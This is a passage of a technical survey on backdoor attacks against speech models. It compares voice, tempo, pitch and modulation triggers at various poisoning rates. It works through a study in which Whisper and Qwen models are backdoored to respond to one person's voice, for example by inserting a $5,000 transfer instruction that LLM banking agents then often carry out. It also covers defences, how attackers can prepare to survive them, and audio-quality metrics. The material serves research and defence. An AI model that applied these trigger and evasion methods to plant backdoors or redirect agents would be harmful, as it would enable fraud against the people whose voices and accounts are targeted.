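| Trigger | Attack success rate, four models | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion | 92.3–99.6% | 100% |
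| Raised pitch plus a short masked tone | 90.1–95.8% | 98% |
| Raised pitch alone | 73.1–85.7% | Not tested |
| Ultrasonic tone | 97.1–99.3% | 100% |
| Ambient sound | 99.2–99.9% | 0% |

An attacker who cares only about the attack success rate has no reason to use a generator here, because the ambient sound did best on every model and the ultrasonic tone was about as reliable as voice conversion. The generator's advantage is concealment. Listeners noticed the ambient sound every time, and although they can't hear ultrasound, it shows up clearly in a frequency plot and a simple filter removes it. When Cai and colleagues played clips from half a metre away, voice conversion also had a higher average attack success rate (80%) than the pitch trigger with its masked tone (53%).

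Some triggers need no generator and leave nothing to filter out. In *Speed Master*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) slowed recordings down as a trigger for speaker identification. Their main result, an attack success rate of over 99% at a poisoning rate of 0.6%, is for a plain change of speed, which also changes the pitch. The default setting of 0.8 times the original speed lowers the voice considerably, by almost four semitones. When they changed the tempo and preserved the pitch, they used a poisoning rate of 2%, so the paper doesn't show that changing the tempo alone works at 0.6%.

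Both versions of the attack succeeded between 98.7% and 99.6% of the time on two datasets and two models, and lowered accuracy on clean clips by at most 0.7 percentage points. On one automatic quality model, 974 clean clips scored above 3, compared with 913 after the tempo change and 751 after the speed change. Ye and colleagues also trained with simulated echoes and noise, then played 100 clips through a loudspeaker in a conference room, where the tempo version succeeded 90% of the time.

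A later study supports most of this. In *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the speed attack at a 5% poisoning rate on four speaker identification models and got between 93.8% and 98.3%. This is slightly below the original figures despite the higher rate, but still a strong result. The same study introduced two triggers of its own, slow regular variations in the frequency or the loudness of the speech:

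| Trigger, at a 5% poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Largest loss of clean accuracy | Judged natural by 30 people | Through a loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency variation | 97.1–99.2% | 1.6 points | 90.6% | 83% |
| Loudness variation | 94.8–98.0% | 1.8 points | 96.6% | 81% |

With correct labels and 9% of the clips poisoned, these triggers averaged 77% and 76%, close to the results for voice conversion and pitch in the 2023 study. The speech mostly sounds natural despite sizable changes. The loudness trigger multiplies the signal by a factor that varies between 0.3 and 2.0, a range of about 16 decibels. People evidently accept a lot of variation in ordinary speech, as long as the recording contains no out-of-place sounds.

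Even simpler alterations can serve as triggers. *Evil Operation* (2023) used padding, a routine operation in audio processing, to trigger a backdoor in speaker recognition. In *Ouroboros*, a constant low tone silenced the enhancement models in 95% to 100% of cases. Noise-free speech, which Zhou and colleagues proposed as a less conspicuous trigger, worked about as often.

A generator is convenient but not necessary for planting a single backdoor in a classifier. It matters more when the attacker wants several triggers that don't activate one another. In a 2023 study, Cai and colleagues planted three voice triggers in one model, each with its own false label. Voices chosen at random succeeded 87.7% to 92.3% of the time, and voices chosen to be as different as possible succeeded 92.8% to 97.8%. A generator also helps an attacker who needs far more speech from one person than exists, as with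 the speaker-activated backdoor in the next section.

### A test procedure

A tester should begin with the poisoning rate, because it decides whether the result says anything about a realistic attacker. Most of the studies above alter or relabel clips that are already in the dataset. *Fake the Real*, for example, assumes that the attacker works for the company that trains the model. An outsider can usually only add files. To reach a poisoning rate $\rho$ in a dataset that starts with $N$ clips, the outsider has to add

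$$m = \frac{\rho N}{1-\rho}$$

clips. For a dataset of 20,000 clips, a rate of 1% takes 202 new clips and a rate of 5% takes 1,053. A rate of 60% takes 30,000, more than the original dataset. One determined contributor to a public collection might manage the first of these, and nobody would overlook the last.

The number of clips per label also limits how much of a dataset an attacker can poison without being conspicuous. In a speaker identification dataset with 1,000 equally represented speakers, each has 0.1% of the clips. An attacker who poisons 1% of the dataset and labels every poisoned clip with one speaker's name gives that speaker about eleven times the normal share.

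It is better to test several poisoning rates than one, because an attack's success can fall sharply at lower rates. *MasterKey* (2023), a backdoor attack on speaker verification, succeeded 100% of the time at a poisoning rate of 15% but only about half the time at 3%. The watermark attack's success rate fell by about as much between 1% and 0.5%. A tester could try 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%, and report the lowest rate at which the attack still works. Success also depends on which clips are poisoned. For one enhancement model in *Ouroboros*, poisoning the recordings with the least noise gave an attack success rate of 99.39%, while poisoning random ones at the same poisoning rate gave 76.33%.

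The tester should set aside the test recordings before generating anything. Otherwise a test clip, or the reference clip for a cloned voice, may end up in training, and the model may simply remember it. The remaining recordings then go into five training sets:

| Training set | What the tester adds to the original data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | The model's ordinary errors |
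| Poisoned | Generated clips with the trigger and false labels | The full attack |
| Mislabelled | The same source clips and false labels, without the trigger | Damage from the wrong labels alone |
| Generated | Clips from the same generator, without the trigger and with correct labels | The effect of having synthetic speech in the training data |
| Simple trigger | The same source clips and false labels, with a tempo change or a tone as the trigger | Whether the generator adds anything |

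If the trigger is a voice, the generated set should include clips converted into other voices, so that the model is trained on the converter's traces with correct labels. If reviewers will check the labels before training, the tester should also build a poisoned set with correct labels, because a result with false labels would overstate the danger. A later section covers screening the poisoned clips before training, which is a separate test.

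Testers should then train every model using the developer's normal process, with several random seeds for each training set. The normal process matters because developers often vary the speed or loudness of clips to make a model more robust. This may weaken a speed or loudness trigger, because the model will also see similar changes with correct labels.

Measurement needs real speech that played no part in training. Untouched recordings give the clean accuracy and the false activation rate, and they should include natural versions of the trigger: slow talkers for a tempo trigger, sad people for an emotion trigger, and the target speaker's own recordings for a voice trigger. If none of 300 such clips activates the backdoor, the true false activation rate could still be about 1%. (With no activations in $n$ clips, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly $3/n$.)

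To measure the attack success rate, the tester adds the trigger to held-out recordings from outside the target class and runs them through both the poisoned model and the control models. Ideally, the tester makes some of the triggers from a new reference clip or with a different generator, because an attacker may not be able to reproduce the original exactly.

Suppose a tester adds 202 converted clips with the label "left" to 20,000 spoken commands, then applies the trigger to 900 held-out clips of other words. The poisoned model labels 630 of them (70%) "left", compared with 18 (2%) for the clean model, 27 (3%) for the mislabelled control and 18 (2%) for the generated control. The attack raises the rate by 68 percentage points over the clean model, and wrong labels alone explain only one of those points, so the backdoor is real. However, a model poisoned with a tempo change labels 612 of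 the same clips (68%) "left" when they carry that trigger instead. A different random seed could easily produce a two-point gap, so any argument for using the generator would have to be based on how the clips sound.

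## A worked case: a backdoor that responds to one person's voice

Krčo and colleagues plant a backdoor in a speech model by fine-tuning it to produce a false output whenever one particular person speaks. That person's ordinary voice activates the backdoor, so the attacker needs no access to the audio that reaches the system later.

The study is more careful than most in this field, particularly in separating training recordings from test recordings. But its headline results come from the most favourable voice it tested, which is clear only from the later tables.

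### What the attacker controls

The attacker could be a dishonest model supplier, an insider at a company that adapts models, or someone who has tampered with a late stage of training. They need access to change the model's weights and some recordings of the target's voice, so public figures are the obvious targets.

Krčo and colleagues tested three false outputs. In the first, the model replaces the whole transcript with "I am hacked". In the second, it adds or removes a "not". In the third, it transcribes the speech and appends an instruction to transfer $5,000. Most measurements use the first, because a program can easily count exact matches with a fixed phrase.

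### Why the model learns to tell speakers apart first

A speech recogniser should write the same words whoever says them, yet it retains information about who is speaking without any obvious need for it. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the final encoder layer of an ordinary Whisper model. The classifier identified the correct speaker from a group of 20 in 92.0% of cases.

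The attack makes this information more prominent before using it. In the first stage, the model learns to distinguish many speakers while it continues to learn transcription. In the second, it is trained on the target's speech paired with the false output and other people's speech paired with correct transcripts. If the model already separates speakers clearly, the second stage only has to connect one of them to the false output. Without the first stage, the model may associate the false output with any feature that the target's clips happen to share, and some clips of other people will have that feature too.

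To test this reasoning, Krčo and colleagues trained a second model on the second stage alone, for just as long. Leaving out the first stage made no clear difference to the attack success rate for the fixed phrase (84.9% without it, 83.5% with it), but lowered the rate for the negation attack from 35.0% to 12.6%. A plausible explanation is that almost any feature of the target's speech can trigger a fixed phrase, whereas the model must combine the speaker's identity with the words to change a sentence correctly.

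The encoder looks different after the two kinds of training. A simple classifier can pick out the target with about 98% accuracy in both models. But along the direction in which the encoder's output varies most, the target's identity explains 72% of the variation after two-stage training and less than 1% after one-stage training. When the researchers copied the output of one late encoder layer from the two-stage model into the one-stage model, it produced the phrase on 12 of 16 clips. They had picked clips that only the two-stage model reacted to, so the result shows that the encoder can carry the backdoor, but not how often it does.

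Fortier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method, using a repeated typewriter click as the trigger. The transcription backdoor worked in 95.9% of cases when they trained only the encoder of a speech language model on poisoned data, but never when they trained only the language model on it.

### The recordings

The main target is the actor Judi Dench, whose voice appears in 59 recording sessions in VoxCeleb2, a collection of speech by public figures. Training used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes of a clone of her voice reading sentences from audiobooks. The test used 190 real clips from 20 sessions not used in training.

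Splitting the data by session is important because clips from one interview share a room and a microphone. If some were in the training set and others in the test set, the model could score well by recognising the recording conditions.

A test using only real speech is equally important. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a speech recogniser trained on cloned children's voices had a word error rate of 2.1% on cloned test speech and 16.4% on real children. A backdoor could show the same gap. The voice-conversion backdoor in *Fake the Real* never responded to the target speaker's own recordings. The most important result from Krčo and colleagues is that their backdoor does respond to the target speaker's real voice.

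In the second stage, all the cloned speech was paired with the false output, and only real speech had correct transcripts. The model may therefore have learned to output the phrase for synthetic speech in general. Testing it on clones of other people's voices would have revealed this, but the false activation tests used real speech.

### Success and false activation

The table covers the fixed phrase. The last two columns show how often other people's speech activated the backdoor in the models that targeted Dench. Parakeet is a speech recogniser from NVIDIA, and FLEURS is the separate set of test recordings mentioned in the first section.

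| Model | Attack success rate, Dench | Four other voices: mean (range) | False activation, VoxCeleb2 | False activation, FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 58.1% (49.9–67.7%) | 1.7% | 0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 61.9% (38.1–80.8%) | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 32.0% (8.3–50.9%) | 3.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 20.5% (3.8–43.1%) | 3.8% | 19.5% |

Dench's voice is an outlier on every model. None of the other four targets (Dev Patel, Michael Sheen, Naomi Watts and Ryan Gosling) came close to her results on Whisper-medium, and on the larger Qwen model the gap is more than 70 percentage points. The study doesn't establish why. If an attacker picks a person's voice for other reasons, such as their access to money, the middle column is a better forecast than the first. A larger model can narrow the gap, however. Whisper-large reached 99.5% for Dench and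 averaged 86.8% for the other four.

The two Qwen models are also much less selective than the speech recognisers, although the difference is clear only on FLEURS. The smaller model's activation rate there has a standard deviation of 25.4 points over three training runs, so the worst run must have activated on about half of the clips, which a buyer would notice within minutes.

Whisper-medium's word error rate on FLEURS roughly doubled after the backdoor was added. Krčo and colleagues compare the backdoored model only with the original Whisper, so the increase could come from the backdoor or from fine-tuning on a narrow set of recordings. Testing a copy fine-tuned in the same way with only correct transcripts would have shown which. The increase was larger for the negation attack, which raised the word error rate on FLEURS from 6.7% to 19.7%.

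### Reading the spread between runs

The averages come from three training runs that differ only in random choices. For Whisper-medium, the mean is 90.2% and the standard deviation is 14.3 points. Because no run can exceed 100%, one run must have reached about 74% and the other two about 97% or more. An attacker who can test several runs before releasing the model will keep the best one.

By the same arithmetic, a mean false activation rate of 1.7% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, on 80 test clips, corresponds to four false activations in one run and none in the other two. Parakeet had none, but 80 clips without a false activation are still compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

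Poor audio makes the results vary more between runs. Krčo and colleagues found that noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech lowered the average to 81.4%, and moderate echo lowered it to 83.5%. They describe both drops as modest, but the standard deviations of 27.7 and 25.4 points imply that the weakest run fell to about 50% in each case.

Over a simulated telephone line, which kept only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz, the backdoor worked 53.2% of the time on average across three runs. The first section noted that one run must have been near 100% and another near zero, which puts the third at about 60%. The same procedure therefore produced backdoors that varied widely in how well they worked over the telephone. The models may have learned to respond to different features of the voice. Zhou and colleagues identified 100 English speakers with 89.3% accuracy using only the sound between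 4 and 8 kHz, all of which a telephone line removes. A model that relied on those frequencies would lose its trigger. Tests of a telephone service should therefore cover several training runs and use a real line.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The attack success rate for the main Whisper-medium setting is 90.2% in the tables but 83.5% in the text on the first training stage. The word error rate on clean audiobook speech for that setting is 4.15% in one table and 3.3% in another. Naomi Watts's starting rate is 53.2% in the main results and 66.4% in the test of defences. Different runs may explain some of this. The tables are the better source because they give the number of runs and the spread, but a difference of a few points between two conditions means little here.

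### People who sound like the target

Randomly chosen speakers are an easy test of whether the backdoor responds only to the target's voice. Krčo and colleagues also tested speakers with the same gender or accent as the target, and the 16 speakers whose voices a speaker verification model rated most similar to the target's. Each speaker contributed 20 clips.

With Watts as the target, Whisper-medium output the phrase for up to 10.9% of clips by the most similar speakers, and 10 of the 16 activated the backdoor at least once. With Sheen as the target, there were almost no false activations on any Whisper model. Similarity scores explain only part of the pattern, because some very similar voices never activated the backdoor.

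A tester should report false activation per speaker as well as overall, because an average can hide a serious problem for a few speakers. When the backdoor in Whisper-large was set to respond to Dench's voice, 22 of the 320 clips by speakers with her accent (about 7%) also activated it. All 22 came from two people, and more than half of their clips were transcribed as "I am hacked". This concentration may also help defenders discover the backdoor, since two people whose transcripts keep failing in the same way are likely to complain.

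### What the cloned speech adds

The attack's success rate on Whisper-medium was 72.6% with two minutes of real speech and no clones, and 90.2% with the 18 minutes of cloned speech. The paper concludes that synthetic speech helps the backdoor generalise.

Both models were trained on 20 minutes of speech. The researchers repeated the two real minutes to fill that time for one model, while the other model's audio included 18 minutes of new sentences. The gain could therefore come from the greater variety of sentences, with no special contribution from the generator.

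Chance is another possible explanation. The real-only runs varied little, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, but the weakest run with cloned speech reached only about 74%, barely above the real-only average. Nearly all of the gain comes from two of the three runs, for one voice on one model.

Research on ordinary training data gives some reason to suspect that variety matters. In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026), adding synthetic speech to a full set of real recordings barely changed the word error rate, which was 8.68% with real speech alone and between 8.56% and 8.88% with the added speech. When simulated room echoes made the synthetic speech more varied, the rate fell as low as 8.01%.

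Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026) give an example of a suitable control in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*. They generated speech with Indian and Korean accents to improve a speech recogniser. To test whether the accents caused the gain, they also generated speech with the same number of pronunciation changes, chosen at random. Much of this speech was hardly intelligible, but fine-tuning on it produced much of the same improvement on real accented speech.

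For the voice backdoor, two further training sets of 20 minutes would separate the explanations:

| Target's speech in training | What it would show |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes of distinct real speech | Whether cloned speech works as well as the same amount of real speech |
| Two real minutes plus copies with altered speed, echo and noise | Whether varied sound is enough, without a generator or new sentences |

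The first would probably have been feasible, since 39 of Dench's sessions were not in the test set. If it also gave about 90%, the clones would be a good substitute for recordings the attacker lacks, and the gain would come from having more distinct speech. The study offers weak evidence for this. Replacing some of the cloned speech with real speech, which raised the amount of real speech from two minutes to four and then six, increased the attack success rate only from 90.2% to 90.7% and then 91.2%. But the standard deviations were 13 to 14 points, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of several points.

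Still, two minutes of real speech, with or without clones, was enough to plant a backdoor that worked most of the time for this one voice. A defender therefore can't count on the target having published too little audio for an attack.

### From a false transcript to a bank transfer

The third false output matters most when a language model acts on the transcript. Krčo and colleagues passed the altered transcripts to four language-model agents that could make payments in a simulated bank. The attack succeeds here only if the speech model inserts the instruction and the agent carries it out.

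The abstract puts these rates at 96.9% and up to 87.5%. The detailed results don't match it. They give an insertion rate of 93.2% for Whisper-medium, and the agent that complied most often, Claude Opus, made the transfer in 82.3% of the cases where the instruction was present. Since the second rate already assumes that the first step succeeded, the two multiply:

$$0.932 \times 0.823 \approx 0.77$$

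About 77% of the target's utterances would lead to a transfer. The table gives the same calculation for the other agents, and for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which inserted the instruction 77.4% of the time:

| Agent | Transfers after insertion, Whisper-medium | Whole chain | Transfers after insertion, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 77% | 76.0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 66% | 70.8% | 55% |
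| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 53% | 94.8% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 45% | 48.9% | 38% |

These products are less precise than they look. The agents received at most 32 transcripts from each of three runs, so 82.3% is about 79 transfers in 96 attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars are too narrow for samples this size and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 79 out of 96, the Wilson interval is about 74% to 89%, which puts the whole chain between roughly 69% and 83%.

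Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the 96 attempts as independent. They come from three trained models and one person's interviews, and Bowyer and colleagues find that intervals which ignore such grouping are unreliable. Results can also vary widely between runs. GPT-4o's 57.3% has a standard deviation of 40.7 points, so its rate must have been below 20% in at least one run.

The calculation also uses Dench's voice, the most favourable one, and the study reports no insertion rates for the other four people. If their rates were as far below Dench's as they were for the fixed phrase, the chain with Claude Opus would work for roughly half of their utterances. That would still be enough for a thief, who needs only one transfer, because the target will speak more than once.

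The execution rates are weak evidence of how well each agent resists manipulation, because the instruction arrived as part of the user's own message, nothing marked it as foreign, and agents are meant to carry out users' requests. A newer agent that follows instructions more reliably might well make the transfer more often. Asking the user to confirm the payment would help more, provided the confirmation doesn't go through the same speech model.

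### Fine-tuning on clean speech

Krčo and colleagues tested two defences, each on two voices. The first was further fine-tuning on correctly transcribed speech, which many companies do anyway when they adapt a model. They used three sets of recordings: VoxPopuli, which contains speech from the European Parliament, and VoxCeleb with and without the target speaker. The table shows the attack success rate before and after:

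| Model and target | Before | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without the target | VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

On Whisper the defence works almost completely, even when the defender doesn't know who the target is. This is consistent with what Fortier and colleagues found when they kept one poisoned part of a system and retrained the rest on clean data, which removed their transcription backdoor. The defence is unreliable on Qwen, where fine-tuning on VoxPopuli barely weakened the backdoor for Watts and only recordings of Watts herself removed it. A defender who doesn't know the target can't choose those recordings, although a company could include speech from the executives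 or staff it most wants to protect.

Neither test used Dench's voice, which produced the strongest backdoor, so it isn't known whether the defence works equally well against a backdoor with a success rate above 90%.

### Disguising the voice

The second defence was voice anonymisation, which changes how a speaker sounds before the recording reaches the model. One method, McAdams, shifts the resonances that give a voice its character but leaves rhythm and intonation unchanged. The other, ASR-BN, extracts the speech content and regenerates it in a different voice.

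Both defenses worked well against an attacker who didn't expect them. McAdams reduced the attack success rate to between 3.4% and 12.9% across the two voices and two models. On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, ASR-BN reduced it to 0.6% for Patel and to zero for Watts.

When the attacker prepared for the defence by adding anonymised clips of the target to the training data, the backdoor worked on 74.0% to 99.1% of clips anonymised with McAdams and on 52.6% to 90.5% of those anonymised with ASR-BN.

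This is less surprising given how much of the speaker's identity these methods preserve. In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues measured how well a speaker verification model recognised disguised speakers after training on speech disguised in the same way. The model's equal error rate was 3.91% on the original recordings, 4.71% with McAdams and 21.28% with ASR-BN, where perfect concealment would give 50%. Krčo and colleagues describe ASR-BN as transcribing the text and speaking it again, but the version Miao and colleagues tested also passes on the original pitch. That may be part of what a model trained this way learns to recognise.

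Anonymisation also makes transcription worse for everyone. In the same evaluation, it raised the word error rate from 1.84% to 4.44% with ASR-BN and to 9.96% with McAdams, which also hides the speaker's identity less well.

Krčo and colleagues did not run the same harder test on fine-tuning. An attacker who expects the buyer to fine-tune the model might be able to train a backdoor that survives it, so the zeros for Whisper apply only to an attacker who did not prepare for fine-tuning.

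## Measuring how good the manipulated audio sounds

The attack success rate doesn't measure whether a person would notice anything wrong with a clip, so most papers also report a signal-to-noise ratio, a PESQ score or a predicted listener rating. Each of these metrics measures something narrow, and claims that an attack "sounds natural" or "is imperceptible" are often stronger than the reported metric supports.

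A tester should judge four things about a clip separately, because it can do well on some and badly on others: whether it sounds natural, whether it matches the original recording, whether people can make out the words, and whether it still sounds like the same speaker. Good voice conversion produces natural, intelligible speech but deliberately changes the speaker. A faint hiss makes a clip match the original less closely but doesn't affect the words or the voice. A cloned sentence with one word swapped may sound natural and like the right speaker even though its content is wrong.

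| Question | Automatic measures | Task for listeners | Most important for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it natural? | UTMOS and other learned predictors; Fréchet Audio Distance for sets of clips | Rate one clip, or choose the more natural of two | Speech generated from scratch |
| Does it match the original? | Signal-to-noise ratio, PESQ, ViSQOL | Rate the clip against the original | Disturbances added to a recording |
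| Are the words intelligible? | STOI; word error rate of a speech recogniser that is not the target | Write down the words | Attacks on speech recognisers |
| Is it the same speaker? | Similarity of speaker embeddings | Judge whether two clips come from one person | Voice cloning and attacks on speaker verification |

### Signal-to-noise ratio

The simplest measure compares the energy of the original recording $x$ with the energy of the change $\delta$, in decibels:

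$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) used public speech recognisers to make adversarial speech, then tested it on fine-tuned versions of the same models. The adversarial speech raised their average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The signal-to-noise ratio was 27 dB or higher, so the disturbance had at most about 1/500 of the energy of the speech ($10^{27/10} \approx 501$). Amplitude is proportional to the square root of energy, so a typical sample of the disturbance was at most about 1/22 the size of a typical speech sample.

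The signal-to-noise ratio covers the whole clip, and most of the energy is in the words, so a steady disturbance that is small by this measure can still be audible in the pauses, where there is no speech to mask it. If the pauses in a clean recording contain only room noise 50 dB below the speech, a disturbance 27 dB below the speech is 23 dB louder than that noise and has 200 times its energy. Conversely, an attack that hides its disturbance under loud speech sounds can have a worse signal-to-noise ratio and be harder to hear.

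The signal-to-noise ratio fails altogether for regenerated speech, because $\delta$ is the difference between the new waveform and the old one, and the two need not line up. For example, delaying a steady 200 Hz tone by 2.5 milliseconds, half a cycle, puts each peak where the original had a trough. The difference has twice the amplitude of the tone and four times its energy, so the ratio is −6 dB, although the tone sounds the same. A vocoder that generates its own phases can produce a waveform uncorrelated with the original even when the two spectrograms agree. If the two waveforms have equal energy, their difference has twice the energy of either, which gives −3 dB, a level at which added noise would be louder than the speech.

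Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, found this problem with music. When they changed the speed or pitch of a clip, or rebuilt its phase, a direct waveform comparison scored the result as completely different from the original, however slight the change. A more tolerant variant of the signal-to-noise ratio also had the opposite fault, because its score hardly changed when a filter removed the high or low frequencies.

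Lanzendörfer and Grötschla (2025) give a cleaner demonstration in *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs*. They compressed speech with the codec EnCodec, then decoded it with both EnCodec's own decoder and the vocoder Vocos. The Vocos output had a lower signal-to-noise ratio (5.05 dB against 6.74 dB), but listeners rated it significantly higher on clean speech. A low ratio therefore gives almost no indication of how a regenerated clip sounds, although a high one is still informative because it means the waveform has barely changed.

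### PESQ, STOI and ViSQOL

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts how listeners would rate a recording after it has passed through a telephone network. It matches the original and altered recordings in loudness and aligns them in time. It then converts both into a representation modelled on human hearing, adds up the differences over time and frequency, and maps the total onto a rating scale. An unaltered recording scores about 4.5. The International Telecommunication Union standardised PESQ in 2001 and later withdrew it in favour of its successor, POLQA. Researchers still use PESQ, partly because code for it is easy to find.

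PESQ is a better measure of regenerated speech than the signal-to-noise ratio, since a constant delay or a change of phase should lower its score only slightly. In the comparison of decoders above, it ranked the two correctly (3.04 for Vocos and 2.66 for EnCodec). But a change of rhythm probably lowers the score even if the new rhythm sounds natural, so PESQ is better suited to attacks that preserve the original timing than to attacks that alter prosody.

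PESQ scores also deserve little weight for the one-word commands in many poisoning studies, because these clips last only about a second. The standard calls for at least 3.2 seconds of active speech in the reference, as de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) point out in *The PESQetarian*.

STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) splits the original and manipulated recordings into frequency bands and tracks how the loudness of each band changes over a fraction of a second. The score is the average correlation between the two recordings' loudness patterns, and a score near 1 means the patterns are nearly the same. STOI is a reasonable guide to whether noise has made the words unintelligible, but it doesn't show which words a person hears. For example, changing "light" to "night" alters only a small part of a sentence, so it would hardly change the score.

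ViSQOL compares the spectrograms of the original and altered recordings. It matches short patches of the original to the most similar patches in the altered recording, then converts the average similarity into a predicted quality rating. It has separate modes for speech and general audio.

Nafez and colleagues ran PESQ and STOI on about four hours of their adversarial Polish speech. The mean STOI was 0.97, close to perfect, but the mean PESQ was 3.0, which is 1.5 points below the score of an unaltered recording. The scores can differ this much because the disturbance was a steady, quiet hiss. It left the rise and fall of the speech intact, which is what STOI measures, and STOI discards silent stretches before comparing. PESQ counts the hiss between words, and Nafez and colleagues attribute most of the lost quality to it.

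The paper concludes that the disturbance "may be faintly audible during pauses", a weaker claim than its description of the attack as "nearly imperceptible". The analysis includes no listening test. A short test with headphones and sentences that contain pauses would show which description is accurate.

Many papers also use a speech recogniser's word error rate to measure intelligibility. This can't work when the recogniser is the target, because the attack causes its errors. An unrelated recogniser is better, though the attack may transfer to it. Even without an attack, transcription can become less accurate while measured sound quality improves. de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, cleaned noisy recordings with a generative model. The POLQA score rose from 2.03 to 2.98, while a recogniser's word accuracy fell from 90.6% to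 86.4%. They used only recognisers without a strong language model, since a language model can guess a damaged word from its context and so hide the damage.

### Speaker similarity

Researchers usually test whether two clips have the same speaker by computing an embedding of each with a speaker verification model and taking the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The result depends on the voice, but also on several factors unrelated to it.

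Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, tested seven such models with a neat control. They divided one person's recordings into two groups, altered one group, and measured how well the model could tell the groups apart. The speaker is the same throughout, so the equal error rate should be 50%, the result of guessing. Anything lower means that the model treats the alteration as a change of speaker. The table shows three of the models:

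| Difference between the groups | ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM Large + ECAPA-TDNN | GE2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Short clips against long clips | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| White noise at 40 dB | 47% | 48% | 42% |
| White noise at 20 dB | 34% | 38% | 15% |
| Less treble | 38% | 32% | 1% |
| Less treble, then corrected | 50% | 45% | 50% |

A clone that is shorter, noisier or duller than the reference will therefore score lower on similarity even if the voice is perfect. Recordings that match in length, noise and frequency balance may score higher, which could help explain why some clones in an earlier section scored higher than real recordings of the same people. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend generating the same sentences as in the real recordings so that the lengths match, measuring the noise in both sets, and equalising the generated clips to the frequency balance of the real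 ones. A tester should also report the similarity between separate real recordings of the speaker, because the raw scores mean little without that baseline.

The embeddings also capture some features of speech poorly. Carbonneau and colleagues found that the embeddings predicted average pitch and voice quality well, but speech rate and variation in pitch poorly. A clone could copy a person's timbre, speak with an entirely different rhythm, and still score well.

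The most accurate speaker verification model is not necessarily the best one for measuring how alike two voices sound. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models in 35 ways and compared their scores with listeners' ratings of how alike the voices sounded in 16,905 pairs of clips by different speakers. The correlation between a model's equal error rate, which measures its verification accuracy, and its agreement with the listeners was only +0.07. Two versions of ECAPA-TDNN, trained with different loss functions, had the same equal error rate of 1.47%, but their correlations with listeners were 0.11 and 0.41.

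Models that used fewer independent directions to spread speakers apart agreed better with listeners. When Chen and colleagues forced one model to describe each voice with only three numbers, its correlation with listeners rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but it became far worse at verification. Most pairs had only about two ratings, which adds noise and probably lowers all the correlations. The models can still tell whether two recordings are of the same person, which is easier than judging how alike two strangers sound.

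Embedding similarity indicates whether a speaker verification system might accept a clip, but it doesn't show whether a friend of the speaker would. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) repeats its comparison with four different embedding models in case the result depends on the choice of model. This precaution takes little extra work, and it matters most for attacks on speaker identification, because the model under attack can't provide an independent measure of voice similarity.

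Measures of emotion, which matter for triggers that alter a speaker's mood, have similar problems. *The False Resonance* (2026) finds that similarity scores from emotion recognition models are badly distorted by what is said and who is speaking. The scores also don't match listeners' preferences.

### Fréchet Audio Distance

Fréchet Audio Distance compares two sets of clips instead of two clips. An encoder turns every clip into an embedding. The measure then summarises the real set by its mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$ (how the numbers vary, separately and together), does the same for the generated set, and computes

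$$\text{FAD} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose that an embedding were a single number, with mean 0 and variance 1 for real clips and mean 0.5 and variance 1.44 for generated ones. The distance would be $0.25 + (1 + 1.44 - 2 \times 1.2) = 0.29$. Most of it comes from the shift in the mean and a little from the wider spread.

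The measure doesn't need a matching original for each clip, which makes it convenient for speech generated from scratch. But it can't show whether any particular clip sounds bad, and the average may hide one ruined adversarial clip in a hundred. It also doesn't account for which clip goes with which sentence, so shuffling the transcripts would leave the score unchanged.

An attack study may have only a hundred successful clips, which is a small set for estimating the Fréchet Audio Distance. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), estimates from small sets are noisy and generally too high. A tester can guard against this by comparing sets of equal size and by reporting the distance between two random groups of real recordings as a baseline. The Kernel Audio Distance removes the bias but not the noise, and it isn't clearly better in practice. *Towards Evaluating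 Generative Audio* (2025) compares the two distances using embeddings from neural codecs and finds that the Fréchet distance agrees more closely with listeners.

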